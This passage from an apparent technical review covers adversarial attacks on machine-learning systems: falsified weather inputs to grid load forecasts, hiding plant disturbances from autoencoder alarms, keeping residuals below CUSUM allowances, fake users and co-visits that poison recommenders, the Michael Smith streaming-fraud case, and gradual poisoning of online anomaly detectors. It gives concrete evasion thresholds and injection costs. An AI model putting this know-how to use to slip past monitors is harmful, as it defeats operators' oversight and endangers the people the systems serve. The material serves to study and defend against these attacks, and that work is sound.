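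Chen and colleagues then used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators, which had to meet the real demand the next day. Forecasts that were too high mainly wasted money by starting unnecessary plants, while low forecasts were more dangerous because the schedule included a reserve of only 3% of forecast demand. Over 70 simulated days, the generators could not meet demand on 19 days with the substitute-model attack and 22 days with the query attack, so the operator had to cut off some customers. On at least 60 days, demand also changed faster than the scheduled generators could follow.

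The second result is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues give no comparable rate for unaltered forecasts. The simulation also had no way to revise the schedule during the day, whereas a real operator might see demand above the forecast by mid-morning and start another plant or import power. The substitute model also learned from the same data as the model under attack, which gave it an advantage. The experiment is good evidence that small, coordinated temperature changes can distort a forecast, but weaker evidence that customers would lose power.

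A grid has less room for error while it recovers from a blackout. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated the recovery of a 123-bus local network divided into four microgrids, each reconnecting its customers in stages. Their attack altered only the few weather values that most affected the load forecast, and they tested each recovery plan against the real demand.

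| Microgrid | Weather values altered | Stage at which the plan failed | Share of demand not restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

The size of the forecast error does not explain these differences. In the fourth microgrid, an error of 21 kilowatts was harmless at the first stage, but an error of 22 kilowatts at the second made the plan fail. All but one of the microgrid's power sources hold a fixed output, and the remaining one absorbs any mismatch. That source could use its full range at the first stage, but afterwards it could change its output only in limited steps. The plan reconnected customers in the same order with and without the attack, so an operator comparing the two sequences would have seen nothing unusual.

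The 22-kilowatt error was less than 1% of the actual demand of 2,844 kilowatts. Ordinary forecasts are often wrong by more than that, and Chen and colleagues' models had average errors of at least 1.5% without any attack. Chao and colleagues assumed the forecast was otherwise accurate. Their result therefore suggests that the recovery plans were fragile in general, and that the larger reserves they recommend would be useful even without an attack on the weather data.

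Recent studies examine how false forecasts affect other decisions. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) concerns factories that shift production to hours when they expect electricity to be cheap. Two attacks on the inputs of a price forecast each changed the forecast significantly, and the study also examines how the harm depends on the flexibility of the production process. A false forecast cannot change the schedule of a factory that runs at a constant rate whatever the price. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies backdoors in forecasts for local electricity networks. An attacker plants a backdoor during training so that a particular input pattern later produces an error the attacker chose.

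Attackers can also poison a forecast by falsifying the demand records used to train the forecasting model. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates this by raising or lowering a share of past values, and proposes a fitting method that gives outliers less influence. The model is an ordinary linear regression, so the threat does not depend on deep learning. The paper also mentions a 2018 incident at a load-forecasting provider, but that isn't evidence that anyone manipulated a forecast.

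### Hiding a disturbance from a learned alarm

Industrial plants use anomaly detectors to flag unusual process behavior. A common learned detector is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce all the sensor readings from normal operation. As a result, it reproduces normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the average squared difference between the readings and their reproduction exceeds a threshold. This difference plays the same role as the residual in state estimation, but the autoencoder learns the relationships between sensors from data instead of taking them from a circuit diagram.

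In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Erba, Taormina and colleagues tested whether an attacker who is already disturbing a water system could hide the disturbance from an anomaly detector. They used data from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and from WADI, a small but real water distribution plant built for research in Singapore, where the detector used 82 sensors. They measured recall, the share of readings taken during a disturbance that the detector flagged.

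Erba and colleagues compared three ways of hiding the disturbance. A replay attack substitutes readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. The optimised attack requires full knowledge of the detector and repeatedly adjusts whichever sensor reading looks most suspicious. The learned attack requires no knowledge of the detector's internals. The attacker trains a second autoencoder on normal readings and uses it to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. The table also shows results for an attacker who could read every sensor but change only the readings from those connected to one of the plant's controllers.

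| Attack | Sensors changed | Recall, simulated network | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | All | 0 | 0.07 |
| Replay | One controller's | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Optimised | All | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Optimised | One controller's | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Learned | All | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Learned | One controller's | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Replaying every sensor's readings works because the recorded readings are consistent with one another. Replaying only some of them can leave a tank level that doesn't match the flow through its pumps, much as changing one meter in the triangle leaves a residual. In the simulated network, partial replays often triggered more alarms than an attack with no concealment, unless the attacker controlled at least 40 of the 43 sensors. But the choice of sensors mattered, since replaying one controller's readings still reduced recall to 0.36. The optimised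 attack worked much better with limited sensor access in WADI, where changing only 4 of the 82 sensors reduced recall to 0.12.

The learned attack still reduced recall to 0.24 when it was trained on only 5% of the normal WADI recordings, about 16 hours, and could change every sensor. It also worked against two other detector designs in the simulated network, presumably because any good detector has to learn the same physics.

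The researchers then ran the detector live in WADI and repeated five disturbances lasting between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five when they were not concealed, and none when either the optimised or the learned attack concealed them. The attacker could change all the sensor readings, and the researchers simulated replacing the readings instead of intercepting them on the network. The calculations were fast enough for a real attack, and the learned version took about 5 milliseconds per set of readings.

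The damage to the plant comes from a separate manipulation of pumps or valves, and these attacks give that manipulation more time by suppressing a warning. How much this matters depends on whether operators would have responded to the warning, and even a detector that was not under attack failed to flag about a third of the readings taken during disturbances. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would stop this kind of attack but would impair normal operation somewhat. If a detector keeps retraining on new readings, an attacker can also gradually change what it treats as normal.

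### Controllers that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trying actions in a simulator and receiving a reward for good results. It acts on the plant directly, so a false reading can change an action with no forecast or alarm in between. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, studied such a controller, which keeps voltages steady in a local electricity network. Once an hour it adjusts transformers, capacitors, batteries and the inverters that connect sources such as solar panels.

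The attacker knew the controller's parameters and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of its nominal value. In simulation, an attack that calculated its changes in one step increased the number of voltage violations from 650 (about one every two hours) to 3,000, while one that refined its changes over 20 steps increased it to 5,437 (4.5 every hour). However, the one-step attack lowered the controller's total reward more, because the reward also counts energy losses and wear on equipment.

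An error of 10% is very large, because utilities commonly aim to keep voltages within about 5% of nominal. An attacker who can introduce errors that large can make a healthy network appear to need urgent correction, which would mislead a conventional controller too. The experiment shows that a false measurement can cause real voltage violations, but it doesn't show that learning made the controller more vulnerable. Chung and Zhang report that training the controller on attacked readings kept voltages stable under attack.

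A controller that acts repeatedly can sometimes recover from false measurements. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) altered the observations of an agent that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated 14-bus grid. At some steps the agent earned more reward than it had without the attack, because it was making up for earlier losses. But *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) found that, even without false data, agents of this kind adapted poorly when power lines were disconnected.

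Learned controllers can also make attacks harder to detect. Many are model-free, meaning they learn which actions work without learning to predict what the plant will do next. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who intercepts the sensor signals and sends the controller readings that suggest safe operation. Without a model of the plant, the controller cannot compute a residual, the difference between a reading and its predicted value. An operator could run a predictive model alongside the controller, but someone would have to build it and keep it accurate.

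### Small errors that add up

The tests described so far mostly judge one set of readings at a time, so an attacker can keep each error just small enough to pass. The operator can also compare new readings with predictions based on earlier ones. A grid's state rarely jumps between readings, so even the perfectly consistent false data in the triangle would look odd if x₁ rose by 0.1 in a second. An attacker can avoid such a jump by introducing the error slowly, and the usual defence is to add up small residuals over time.

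The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let r(t) be the residual at time t, measured against the software's prediction. Starting from S(0) = 0, the detector calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

and raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a threshold. The constant b is an allowance for ordinary error. Residuals larger than b raise the sum and smaller ones lower it, although it can't fall below zero. As *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) explains, this makes the method more sensitive to small, persistent errors than a test of single readings.

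Suppose normal residuals have a standard deviation of 1, b is also 1 and the threshold is 5. An attack that holds the residual at 1.5 would pass a single-reading test with a limit of 3 indefinitely, but the cumulative sum grows by 0.5 with each reading and exceeds the threshold on the eleventh.

If the attacker keeps |r(t)| at or below b, then |r(t)| − b is never positive, so a sum that starts at zero stays at zero. The detector never raises an alarm, no matter how long the attack lasts or how low the threshold is. To do this precisely, the attacker must know what value the software predicts and replace the real reading, because ordinary noise would otherwise push some residuals above b.

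An attacker can do considerable damage even when the residual goes undetected. Suppose software estimates the water level in a tank and, after each reading, moves the estimate by one fifth of the residual. If b is 1 centimetre, the attacker can shift the estimate by 0.2 centimetres per reading, or 12 centimetres an hour at one reading a minute. A controller that keeps the estimated level constant would raise or lower the real level by the same amount. The error keeps growing because a tank doesn't return to its old level by itself. It would eventually stop growing in a process that naturally settles back.

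A smaller b restricts the attacker more but causes more false alarms. If normal residuals have a standard deviation of 1, their average size is about 0.8. With b = 0.7, the sum grows by about 0.1 per reading even without an attack, and passes a threshold of 5 after about 50 readings. With b = 2, false alarms become rare, but the attack that held the residual at 1.5 goes undetected. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it slows the response to real attacks.

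Designers usually choose b and the threshold using data from normal operation. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), which concerns water networks, adjusts both on historical data until the false-alarm rate is acceptable. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a cumulative-sum detector tuned to give false positives less than 5% of the time, and assumes that it misses an attack 30% of the time. In a plant that takes a reading every second, even a 5% false-positive rate could mean a false alarm every 20 seconds. Operators would probably ignore that many alarms or raise b.

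The formula also discards the sign of the residual, which can help reveal an attack. Normal residuals fall on both sides of zero, while an attack that pushes a level steadily upwards produces mostly positive ones. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) therefore adds a check that residuals look random. An attacker who knows about the check can offset each large error with small ones of the opposite sign, but this slows the attack.

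### Stuxnet and the record of real attacks

The best-known case of falsified plant readings is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change by replaying readings recorded during normal operation. Stuxnet shows that a capable attacker can both disturb a machine and conceal the disturbance, as Erba and colleagues' attacks do. But it deceived human operators and conventional monitoring software, not a machine learning component. Its creators had also reached the plant's controllers, which is much deeper access than an attacker needs to alter public weather data.

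An operator can sometimes expose a replay by making a small, unannounced change to a pump or valve and checking whether the readings respond. Erba and colleagues assumed that the control software did not probe the plant this way, so their results may overstate how well a full replay would work against software that does.

None of the studies discussed here documents a real attack on a learned forecast, detector or controller in a working grid or plant. Most of their results come from simulations or recorded data, and the live tests were run in WADI, a plant built for research. Companies have little reason to publish such incidents, and a successful concealment attack might look like an equipment fault, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Attackers may also have had little reason to try, because someone who can already send commands to a plant's pumps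 gains little from fooling its anomaly detector unless the operators rely on that detector to notice trouble.

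## Fake users and fake plays in recommender systems

Recommender systems estimate what people like from views, purchases, ratings and plays. Anyone who opens an account can generate this data, whereas falsifying a meter reading usually requires access to the meter or its link to the control centre. Fake users generate the data through the same interface as real ones, so the platform's record of what each account did can be completely accurate and still give a false picture of what people like.

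### How other people's clicks become a ranking

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of other people. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell may hold a star rating or only a mark for a click or purchase, and most cells are empty. In one of the paper's datasets, of Amazon book reviews, fewer than one in 2,500 cells is filled. The recommender estimates the missing values and shows each user the items with the highest estimates.

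A user-based method looks for people with similar tastes. If sim(u, v) measures how alike users u and v are, from 0 to 1, and r(v, i) is v's rating of item i, a simple prediction for u is

r̂(u, i) = Σ sim(u, v) r(v, i) / Σ sim(u, v)

where both sums run over the users v who have rated the item. Suppose ten people have a similarity of 0.5 to Ana, and each gave a film two stars. The prediction for Ana is two stars. An attacker then adds five fake users whose other ratings match Ana's exactly, and each gives the film five stars. The prediction rises to (10 × 0.5 × 2 + 5 × 1 × 5) / (10 × 0.5 + 5 × 1) = 3.5. Each fake user counts as much as two real ones because it resembles Ana more closely.

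Item-based methods compare columns instead of rows, and recommend items that attract the same people as those the user already likes. Other systems learn a short list of numbers for each user, p(u), and for each item, q(i). They predict an entry by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products:

r̂(u, i) = p(u) · q(i)

Training sets the numbers to reproduce the known entries as closely as possible. Every user's prediction for an item uses the same q(i), so a fake user that changes q(i) can affect predictions even for users it has nothing in common with.

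A "viewed together" list can be even simpler. The platform counts a co-visit each time someone views two items in the same session. It then shows the items with the most co-visits beside each item.

### Fake ratings written by hand

In 2004, Lam and Riedl studied attacks that use fake rating profiles, also called shilling. Each profile gives the highest rating to an item the attacker wants to promote, or the lowest to one the attacker wants to suppress. It must also rate other items, because an account with only one rating doesn't resemble any other user's account.

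*Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) lists four common rules for choosing these other items. A random attack picks them at random and gives them ordinary ratings. An average attack rates each item close to its own average, so the profile matches real users more closely. A bandwagon attack picks very popular items, which many real users have rated. A segment attack picks items that a particular audience likes, such as horror films.

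Hand-made attacks need little inside knowledge, because many sites display average ratings and bestseller lists. But as *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) points out, these attacks aren't fitted to any particular type of recommender, so an attacker can't easily predict how well they will work. The same paper distinguishes fake users, which change the data behind everyone's recommendations, from profile pollution, in which an attacker alters a real user's history and so changes what that one person sees.

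### The price of a place beside a popular item

In 2017, Yang, Gong and Cai proposed an attack on "viewed together" lists that injects fake co-visits instead of fake ratings. Suppose the page for item A recommends two items, and the second has 400 co-visits with A. If the system ranks items by raw co-visit counts, an attacker's item with no co-visits needs 401 fake ones to displace it. If the attacker's item already had 250 real co-visits, it would need only 151 fake ones.

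If the platform counts every visit, one account could make all 401, but if it counts each account only once, the attacker needs 401 accounts.

Raw counts favour items that people view alongside almost everything, so a platform may divide by popularity:

score(A, B) = c(A, B) / f(n(A), n(B))

Here c(A, B) is the number of co-visits, n is an item's total views, and f is a rule the platform chooses. In the rules below, A's own views affect every candidate equally, so they don't change the order. Suppose the item in the second slot has 10,000 views. The table shows how many fake co-visits the attacker's item needs if it starts with no real co-visits and each fake one also adds a view.

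| Views of the attacker's item | Raw counts | Divided by square root of views | Divided by views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 401 | 49 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 401 | 409 | 417 |
| 100,000 | 401 | 1,273 | 4,167 |

Dividing by views makes the popular item about ten times harder to promote but the obscure one 80 times easier. This tradeoff is bad for the platform, because the items that most need fake co-visits to get recommended are usually obscure. Adding a constant to every item's view count reduces the problem. With 1,000 added, the obscure item needs 42 fake co-visits instead of 5. A platform could also ignore any pair of items below a minimum number of co-visits.

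The attacker must also decide where to use a limited number of fake co-visits. If the recommender ranks items by raw counts, an attacker with 1,000 fake co-visits could take the last slot on two pages like A's, or on 47 pages where the item now in that slot has only 20 co-visits. If pages like A's get 10,000 visitors a day each and the smaller pages get 500 each, the 47 smaller pages reach 23,500 visitors a day, compared with 20,000 for the two larger ones. Yang, Gong and Cai fitted their attack to the type of recommender by treating such choices as an optimisation problem.

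### Choosing fake users by optimisation

The same idea works for recommenders that learn. The attacker chooses the fake users' data, F, knowing that the platform will later train on it together with the real data, R. This gives a problem with two levels:

choose F to minimise L_attack(θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L_train(R, F; θ)

The model's parameters are θ, and L_train is the error that ordinary training reduces. L_attack is low when the trained model recommends the attacker's item to many real users. The attacker can add only a limited number of fake users, and each may click only a limited number of items. Every change to F leads to a different trained model, so the attacker has to estimate the result of training to know whether a change helps.

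Attackers can't try every combination of fake clicks, because three fake users who each pick 100 films from a list of 3,416 can do so in more than 10⁵⁰⁰ ways. Instead, they treat each yes-or-no click as a continuous number, calculate which changes would lower L_attack most, and round the result back to clicks. They don't have the platform's model, so they do this calculation on a substitute model they train themselves.

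*IndirectAD* adds an intermediate item to this method. Some items are hard to promote because they are too far from what the intended audience likes. Mao and colleagues therefore look for a "trigger" item that is easier to promote to those people, testing each candidate with one round of optimisation on the stand-in. The fake users then click on both the trigger and the target, so the recommender learns to associate the two. In the main experiments, the optimisation gives equal weight to promoting each item:

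L_attack = ½ L_target + ½ L_trigger

The tests used four public datasets: Amazon books, Amazon arts and crafts products, Steam games and MovieLens films. Mao and colleagues used WRMF, a model of the p(u) · q(i) type, as the stand-in, and attacked another copy of WRMF and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. The table gives the share of intended users for whom Mult-VAE put the target item in the top 20 recommendations. The earlier attack is by Tang and colleagues. Fake users made up about 0.1% of the users in the half of the data that the attacker worked with.

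| Dataset | Real users | Fake users | No attack | Earlier attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 21,965 | 10 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.76% |
| Amazon Arts | 19,008 | 9 | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.78% |
| Steam | 31,971 | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.94% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3 | 6.41% | 6.41% | 6.72% |

IndirectAD's best result on Amazon Books was 1.14%, against WRMF, the same type of model as the stand-in. With half as many fake users, its rate against Mult-VAE fell to 0.48% on Books, 0.17% on Arts and 0.12% on Steam. Mao and colleagues point out that earlier attacks typically needed fake users equal to more than 1% of the user base, so an attack that has an effect at 0.05% needs far fewer.

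The effect is small. All the rates for Books are multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests that each was measured on about 1,050 real users. If so, ten fake users got the target onto the lists of eight real ones. The MovieLens gains may be mostly chance, because the rate without an attack differed by up to 0.63 percentage points between the tests at 0.1% and those at 0.05%. That difference is larger than five of the six gains that IndirectAD achieved there.

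The amount of data per item probably explains much of the difference between datasets. The average book has about 8 interactions, so ten fake users clicking on it can more than double its total. The average film on MovieLens has about 233, so three more hardly matter. The share of fake users among those who have interacted with an item may therefore be a more useful measure than their share of all users on the platform.

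### When the stand-in is the wrong model

An optimised attack can lose effectiveness when the platform's model differs from the attacker's stand-in. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RevAdv, an earlier attack, by trying to promote five randomly chosen films on MovieLens-1M. On WRMF, the stand-in model used to optimise the attack, RevAdv increased the rate at which those films appeared in users' top ten by 32%. On three other models, the increase was only 16%, 18% and 22%. These are relative gains, so a 16% increase would turn a rate of 1% into 1.16%.

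Xie and colleagues try to make the fake profiles work on more models by adding a third level to the problem:

choose F to minimise the largest value of L_attack(θ* + Δ), over all changes Δ of size at most ε

After training the stand-in, the method finds the small change to its parameters that weakens the attack most. It then improves the fake profiles against that altered model and repeats the process. Xie and colleagues report that the attacks transferred significantly better to other models in tests on three real-world datasets.

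The reasoning is that the worst-case loss over all plausible models is an upper limit on the average loss, so reducing the worst case should help on average. But the average may not fall when its upper limit does, and slightly changing one model's parameters isn't the same as using a different design. The method could still work if the profiles that fail to transfer are mainly those that depend on exact parameter values. The method also assumes the attacker has the platform's real interaction data, for example from public profiles, while IndirectAD's attacker has only part of it.

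### From old datasets to live platforms

In both studies, the researchers added fake rows to a public dataset, trained a recommender on the result and counted changes in its recommendation lists. A deployed platform differs in ways that could stop the attack. Popular items have far more data, and the ranking may combine several models and many other signals. On a platform with a million users, even 0.05% means 500 fake accounts, each of which has to get through registration and behave plausibly over time. Mao and colleagues list bot and fraud detection among the obstacles their experiments leave out, and describe their datasets as benchmarks, not substitutes for an industrial platform.

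Offline tests could also underestimate the danger. A live attacker can check whether the item has appeared in recommendations and adjust the fake users. Large platforms have many niche items with only a few interactions, where a handful of fake accounts could have as much effect as they did for Amazon books. And if real people click on a promoted item, the system may recommend it more, an effect that an experiment with a single round of training can't measure.

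Yang, Gong and Cai tested their fake co-visits on real services, which makes their paper more relevant to this question than most. But the tests date from 2017, and platforms may have since changed how they count visits. Recent public evidence is mostly about the volume of fake activity, not its effect on rankings. Pye (2026), in *Apple Music Has Flagged 2B Fraudulent Streams. Here's What I Actually See*, cites Apple Music's statement that it found and stopped paying for 2 billion fraudulent streams in 2025, and Deezer's statement that 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks on its service were fraudulent. These are the companies' own figures for fraud they caught, and they don't show how much went undetected or whether any of the fraud changed what real listeners heard.

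### Finding the fake profiles

Fake users who follow one rule tend to resemble one another. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) plotted users by the numbers a recommender had learned to represent them, and found that hand-made fake users could form clusters. Optimised fake users were harder to identify. In one attack, the items they clicked on differed only marginally in popularity from the items real users chose. But they could still cluster in some models' representations, so a platform that has found a few of them can examine their neighbours. A detector that uses a different model's representations may miss the cluster.

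A detector may also notice IndirectAD because many new accounts share the same unlikely pair of items. Mao and colleagues studied a version in which only some fake users click on both items, which weakens both the pattern and the attack's effect. A detector can therefore reduce the harm without catching any fake users, if attackers weaken the attack to avoid it.

Small attacks are hard to detect because fake users are so rare that even an accurate detector can flag mostly real ones. Suppose that 500 of a platform's million users are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real users. It flags 450 fake users and nearly 10,000 real ones, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts are fake. Suspending every flagged account would punish more than 20 real people for each fake user. Leaving the flagged accounts' clicks out of the training data would do much less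 harm, since most of the real users would notice little difference.

### Michael Smith and the royalty pool

In one of the best-documented cases of fake users on live platforms, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used automated accounts from 2017 to 2024 to play his own songs and collect royalties from services such as Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), he had as many as 10,000 active accounts at times, and paid people in the United States and abroad to register them under false names.

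The most quoted figure in the case, 661,440 streams a day, comes from an email that Smith sent himself in October 2017. He had 1,040 accounts and estimated that each could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per stream, this would have earned him $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. He didn't start using AI-generated songs until a year later, though news reports often connect the figure with them.

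The fraud then grew well beyond that estimate. In February 2024, Smith claimed more than 4 billion streams since 2019, an average of over 2 million a day. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* (2026) quotes prosecutors as saying that his accounts played his songs 80.9 million times in April 2023 through family plans on YouTube Music. Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million plays through such plans that month. These figures cover only family plans, so they don't show that Smith had more plays than Swift overall.

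Smith could turn plays into money because streaming services generally pay royalties from a shared pool. If the pool is P and all songs together have S real streams, an artist with s streams receives

P × s / S

When a pool of P dollars is divided in proportion to streams, adding F fake streams to S real ones gives the fraudster P × F / (S + F) and reduces the payment to an artist with s real streams from P × s / S to P × s / (S + F). Suppose the pool is $1 million and there are 200 million real streams. Two million fake streams would earn about $9,900, and an artist with a million real streams would receive about $4,950 instead of $5,000.

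Each artist loses only 1%, which is hard to notice. Smith's lawyers argued that his scheme had little effect on artists and songwriters, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). Prosecutors and music industry groups disputed this, and the formula supports them, since the fraudster's royalties come out of other people's payments. The services' costs hardly change if they pay out a fixed share of revenue. Smith added to that revenue, because he put $1.3 million of his royalties onto debit cards to pay for subscriptions and promote the scheme.

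He avoided detection partly by spreading the plays over a huge number of songs. In one email, he complained that a song "comes down" if it gets too many streams. An AI music company supplied him with hundreds of thousands of tracks. Even with only 100,000 tracks, 4 billion streams would average about 20 plays a day per song, which would not stand out. But an account that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one about every two and a quarter minutes, day and night, so checks on individual listeners had a better chance of exposing the fraud than checks on individual songs.

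Several companies became suspicious of Smith. A distributor warned him about one song in March 2018, and that October it planned to remove his releases after several stores reported abuse. In March 2019, a streaming service told another distributor that it believed he had committed fraud. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some songwriters' royalties in the United States, stopped paying him in 2023. Smith denied everything each time, and for years, when one company acted on its suspicions, others kept paying him.

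News outlets have identified the streaming service as Spotify. Music Business Worldwide's *Musician accused of $10m AI streaming fraud scam pleads not guilty* reports Spotify's claim that its controls limited Smith to about $60,000 of the $10 million that prosecutors then alleged, even though Spotify typically accounts for about half of streaming. If the claim is right, early detection saved Spotify's royalty pool a lot of money, but it may also have led Smith to direct more of his bots to other services.

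Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted a term closer to four years. He must also forfeit $8,091,843.64 and serve two years of supervised release, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). The case was the first of its kind in the United States, but in March 2024 a Danish court had sentenced a man to 18 months for using bots to inflate the streams of 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide.

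Services have also introduced financial penalties. Pye explains that Apple Music can now impose a penalty of up to 50% on top of withholding the revenue from fraudulent streams. However, penalties could encourage someone to send bots to a rival's channel.

The indictment doesn't mention recommendations, and no effect on them appears to be documented. Smith exploited automatic payments based on play counts, and such payments work the same way whether or not a machine learning model is involved. The indictment doesn't establish whether the services' fraud detection systems used machine learning.

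His method would also have been a poor way to influence a recommender. Someone promoting a song needs to concentrate plays on it and connect it with music that real people like. Smith kept the plays of each song low, and his software made the accounts play only music that he controlled. A recommender that counts which songs are listened to together would have linked his songs mainly to each other, so a listener who had never played one would have had little chance of seeing any of them.

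## Attacks that feedback loops amplify

The experiments on fake users trained a recommender only once. On a live platform, the feedback loop keeps running, so an attack's effect can shrink or grow with each cycle.

Feedback reaches a model in two ways. First, a model's outputs can change what people do next, even if nobody retrains the model. If someone likes a post about running and the feed then shows more posts like it, that person's later likes come from a narrower selection. Second, outputs, or people's judgments of them, can become training data and change the model itself. Some mail filters, for example, learn from users clicking "spam" and "not spam". McGraw and colleagues also repeat a rumour that Google Translate once trained on web pages it had translated itself.

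### When a push dies out and when it grows

Suppose an attacker gives a post 100 fake clicks, and the extra exposure from each click brings g more clicks from real people. Those clicks bring further exposure, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

100 × (1 + g + g² + …) = 100 / (1 − g)

With g = 0.5 the post ends up with 200 clicks, and with g = 0.9 it ends up with 1,000. In both cases each round is smaller than the last, so the effect dies out unless the attacker keeps adding clicks. With g = 1.1 each round is 10% larger than the last, and the growth continues without the attacker until no interested people are left.

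On a real platform, g changes during the attack. A post with 100 fake clicks may stay too far down the ranking for anyone to see, while 1,000 might put it on the first screen, where clicks from real users sustain it. Users can also lower g by ignoring a bad post or reporting it. The best target for an attacker is therefore a system where the attack also weakens the response that would correct it.

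### A detector that learns from what it accepts

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can push one of the simplest learning alarms. The detector represents each request to a web server as a point. It keeps the average, or centre, of the requests it has accepted, and flags any request that lies further than a radius r from that centre. Normal traffic changes with the time of day and with new software, so the detector uses online learning. When it accepts a request x, it moves its centre c like this:

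new c = c + (x − c)/n

Here n is the window, which is roughly the number of past requests that still count.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that now lies outside the circle. The attacker first sends requests just inside the edge, on the side nearest the malicious one. The detector accepts them as normal and moves its centre towards them. Kloft and Laskov prove that points at the edge move the centre fastest under this update rule.

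Let c be the distance the centre has moved in the attacker's direction, starting from 0. The attacker supplies a share v of the accepted points. Each attack point lies at c + r and moves the centre forward by r/n. Normal points average 0, so each one moves it back by c/n on average. The expected drift per update is

(v r − (1 − v) c) / n

At first c is small and the attacker makes quick progress. But the normal points pull harder as the centre moves away from them, and the two effects balance when

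c = v r / (1 − v)

With a 20% share the centre settles near 0.25r, and with a 10% share near 0.11r. Sending more requests at the same share doesn't move it past that point. The window affects only how fast the centre gets there. With a 20% share, the centre gets halfway to its limit after about 870 accepted requests if n = 1,000, and after about 8,700 if n = 10,000.

This protection disappears if the attacker supplies all the data, because nothing pulls the centre back. The centre then moves by one radius for every n points, for as long as the attack lasts. A detector that never discards old data is much harder to move. Shifting its centre by one, two or three radii takes at least 1.7, 6.4 or 19 times as many points, respectively, as it began with. But it would also respond more and more slowly to real changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of online learning.

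Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on 2,950 normal web requests recorded at a German research institute and on examples of 20 kinds of exploit, which they had adjusted to resemble normal requests in everything except the malicious content. Each exploit lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the edge of the circle, so by the formula an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of one exploit with a predicted share of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Supplying that much of the traffic would be hard on a popular site but fairly easy on one with few visitors.

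The limit of v r/(1 − v) depends on the assumption that the detector keeps accepting normal points however far the centre moves. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and later drop it. As the circle moves, normal requests on the side away from the attack fall outside it. The detector flags these requests and stops learning from them, though they would have pulled the centre back hardest. Suppose the attacker sends 20% of all requests and the detector now rejects half of the normal ones. The attacker's share of the accepted points rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%, and the centre can move to at least 0.5r. That may push more normal requests outside the circle, so an attack that would have stalled can start to accelerate.

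The rejected requests also give the attack away, because each one is a false alarm. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores a safe version of the detector and pauses learning if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The average displacement then can't exceed

r (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With a 20% share and α = 0.5%, this is 0.256r, almost the same as the limit under the artificial assumption. The rule works by stopping the attack before many normal requests drop out.

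### Poisoning a detector week by week

An attacker can also spread the poisoning over several rounds of training. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this in *ANTIDOTE*, using a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity links that connect cities. The detector looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit them.

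Before the flood, the attacker adds junk traffic, or chaff, to the route the flood will take. This makes traffic on that route vary more. PCA bases its normal patterns on the largest variations in traffic, so those patterns come to include the extra variation, and the later flood leaves less unexplained traffic to trigger an alarm.

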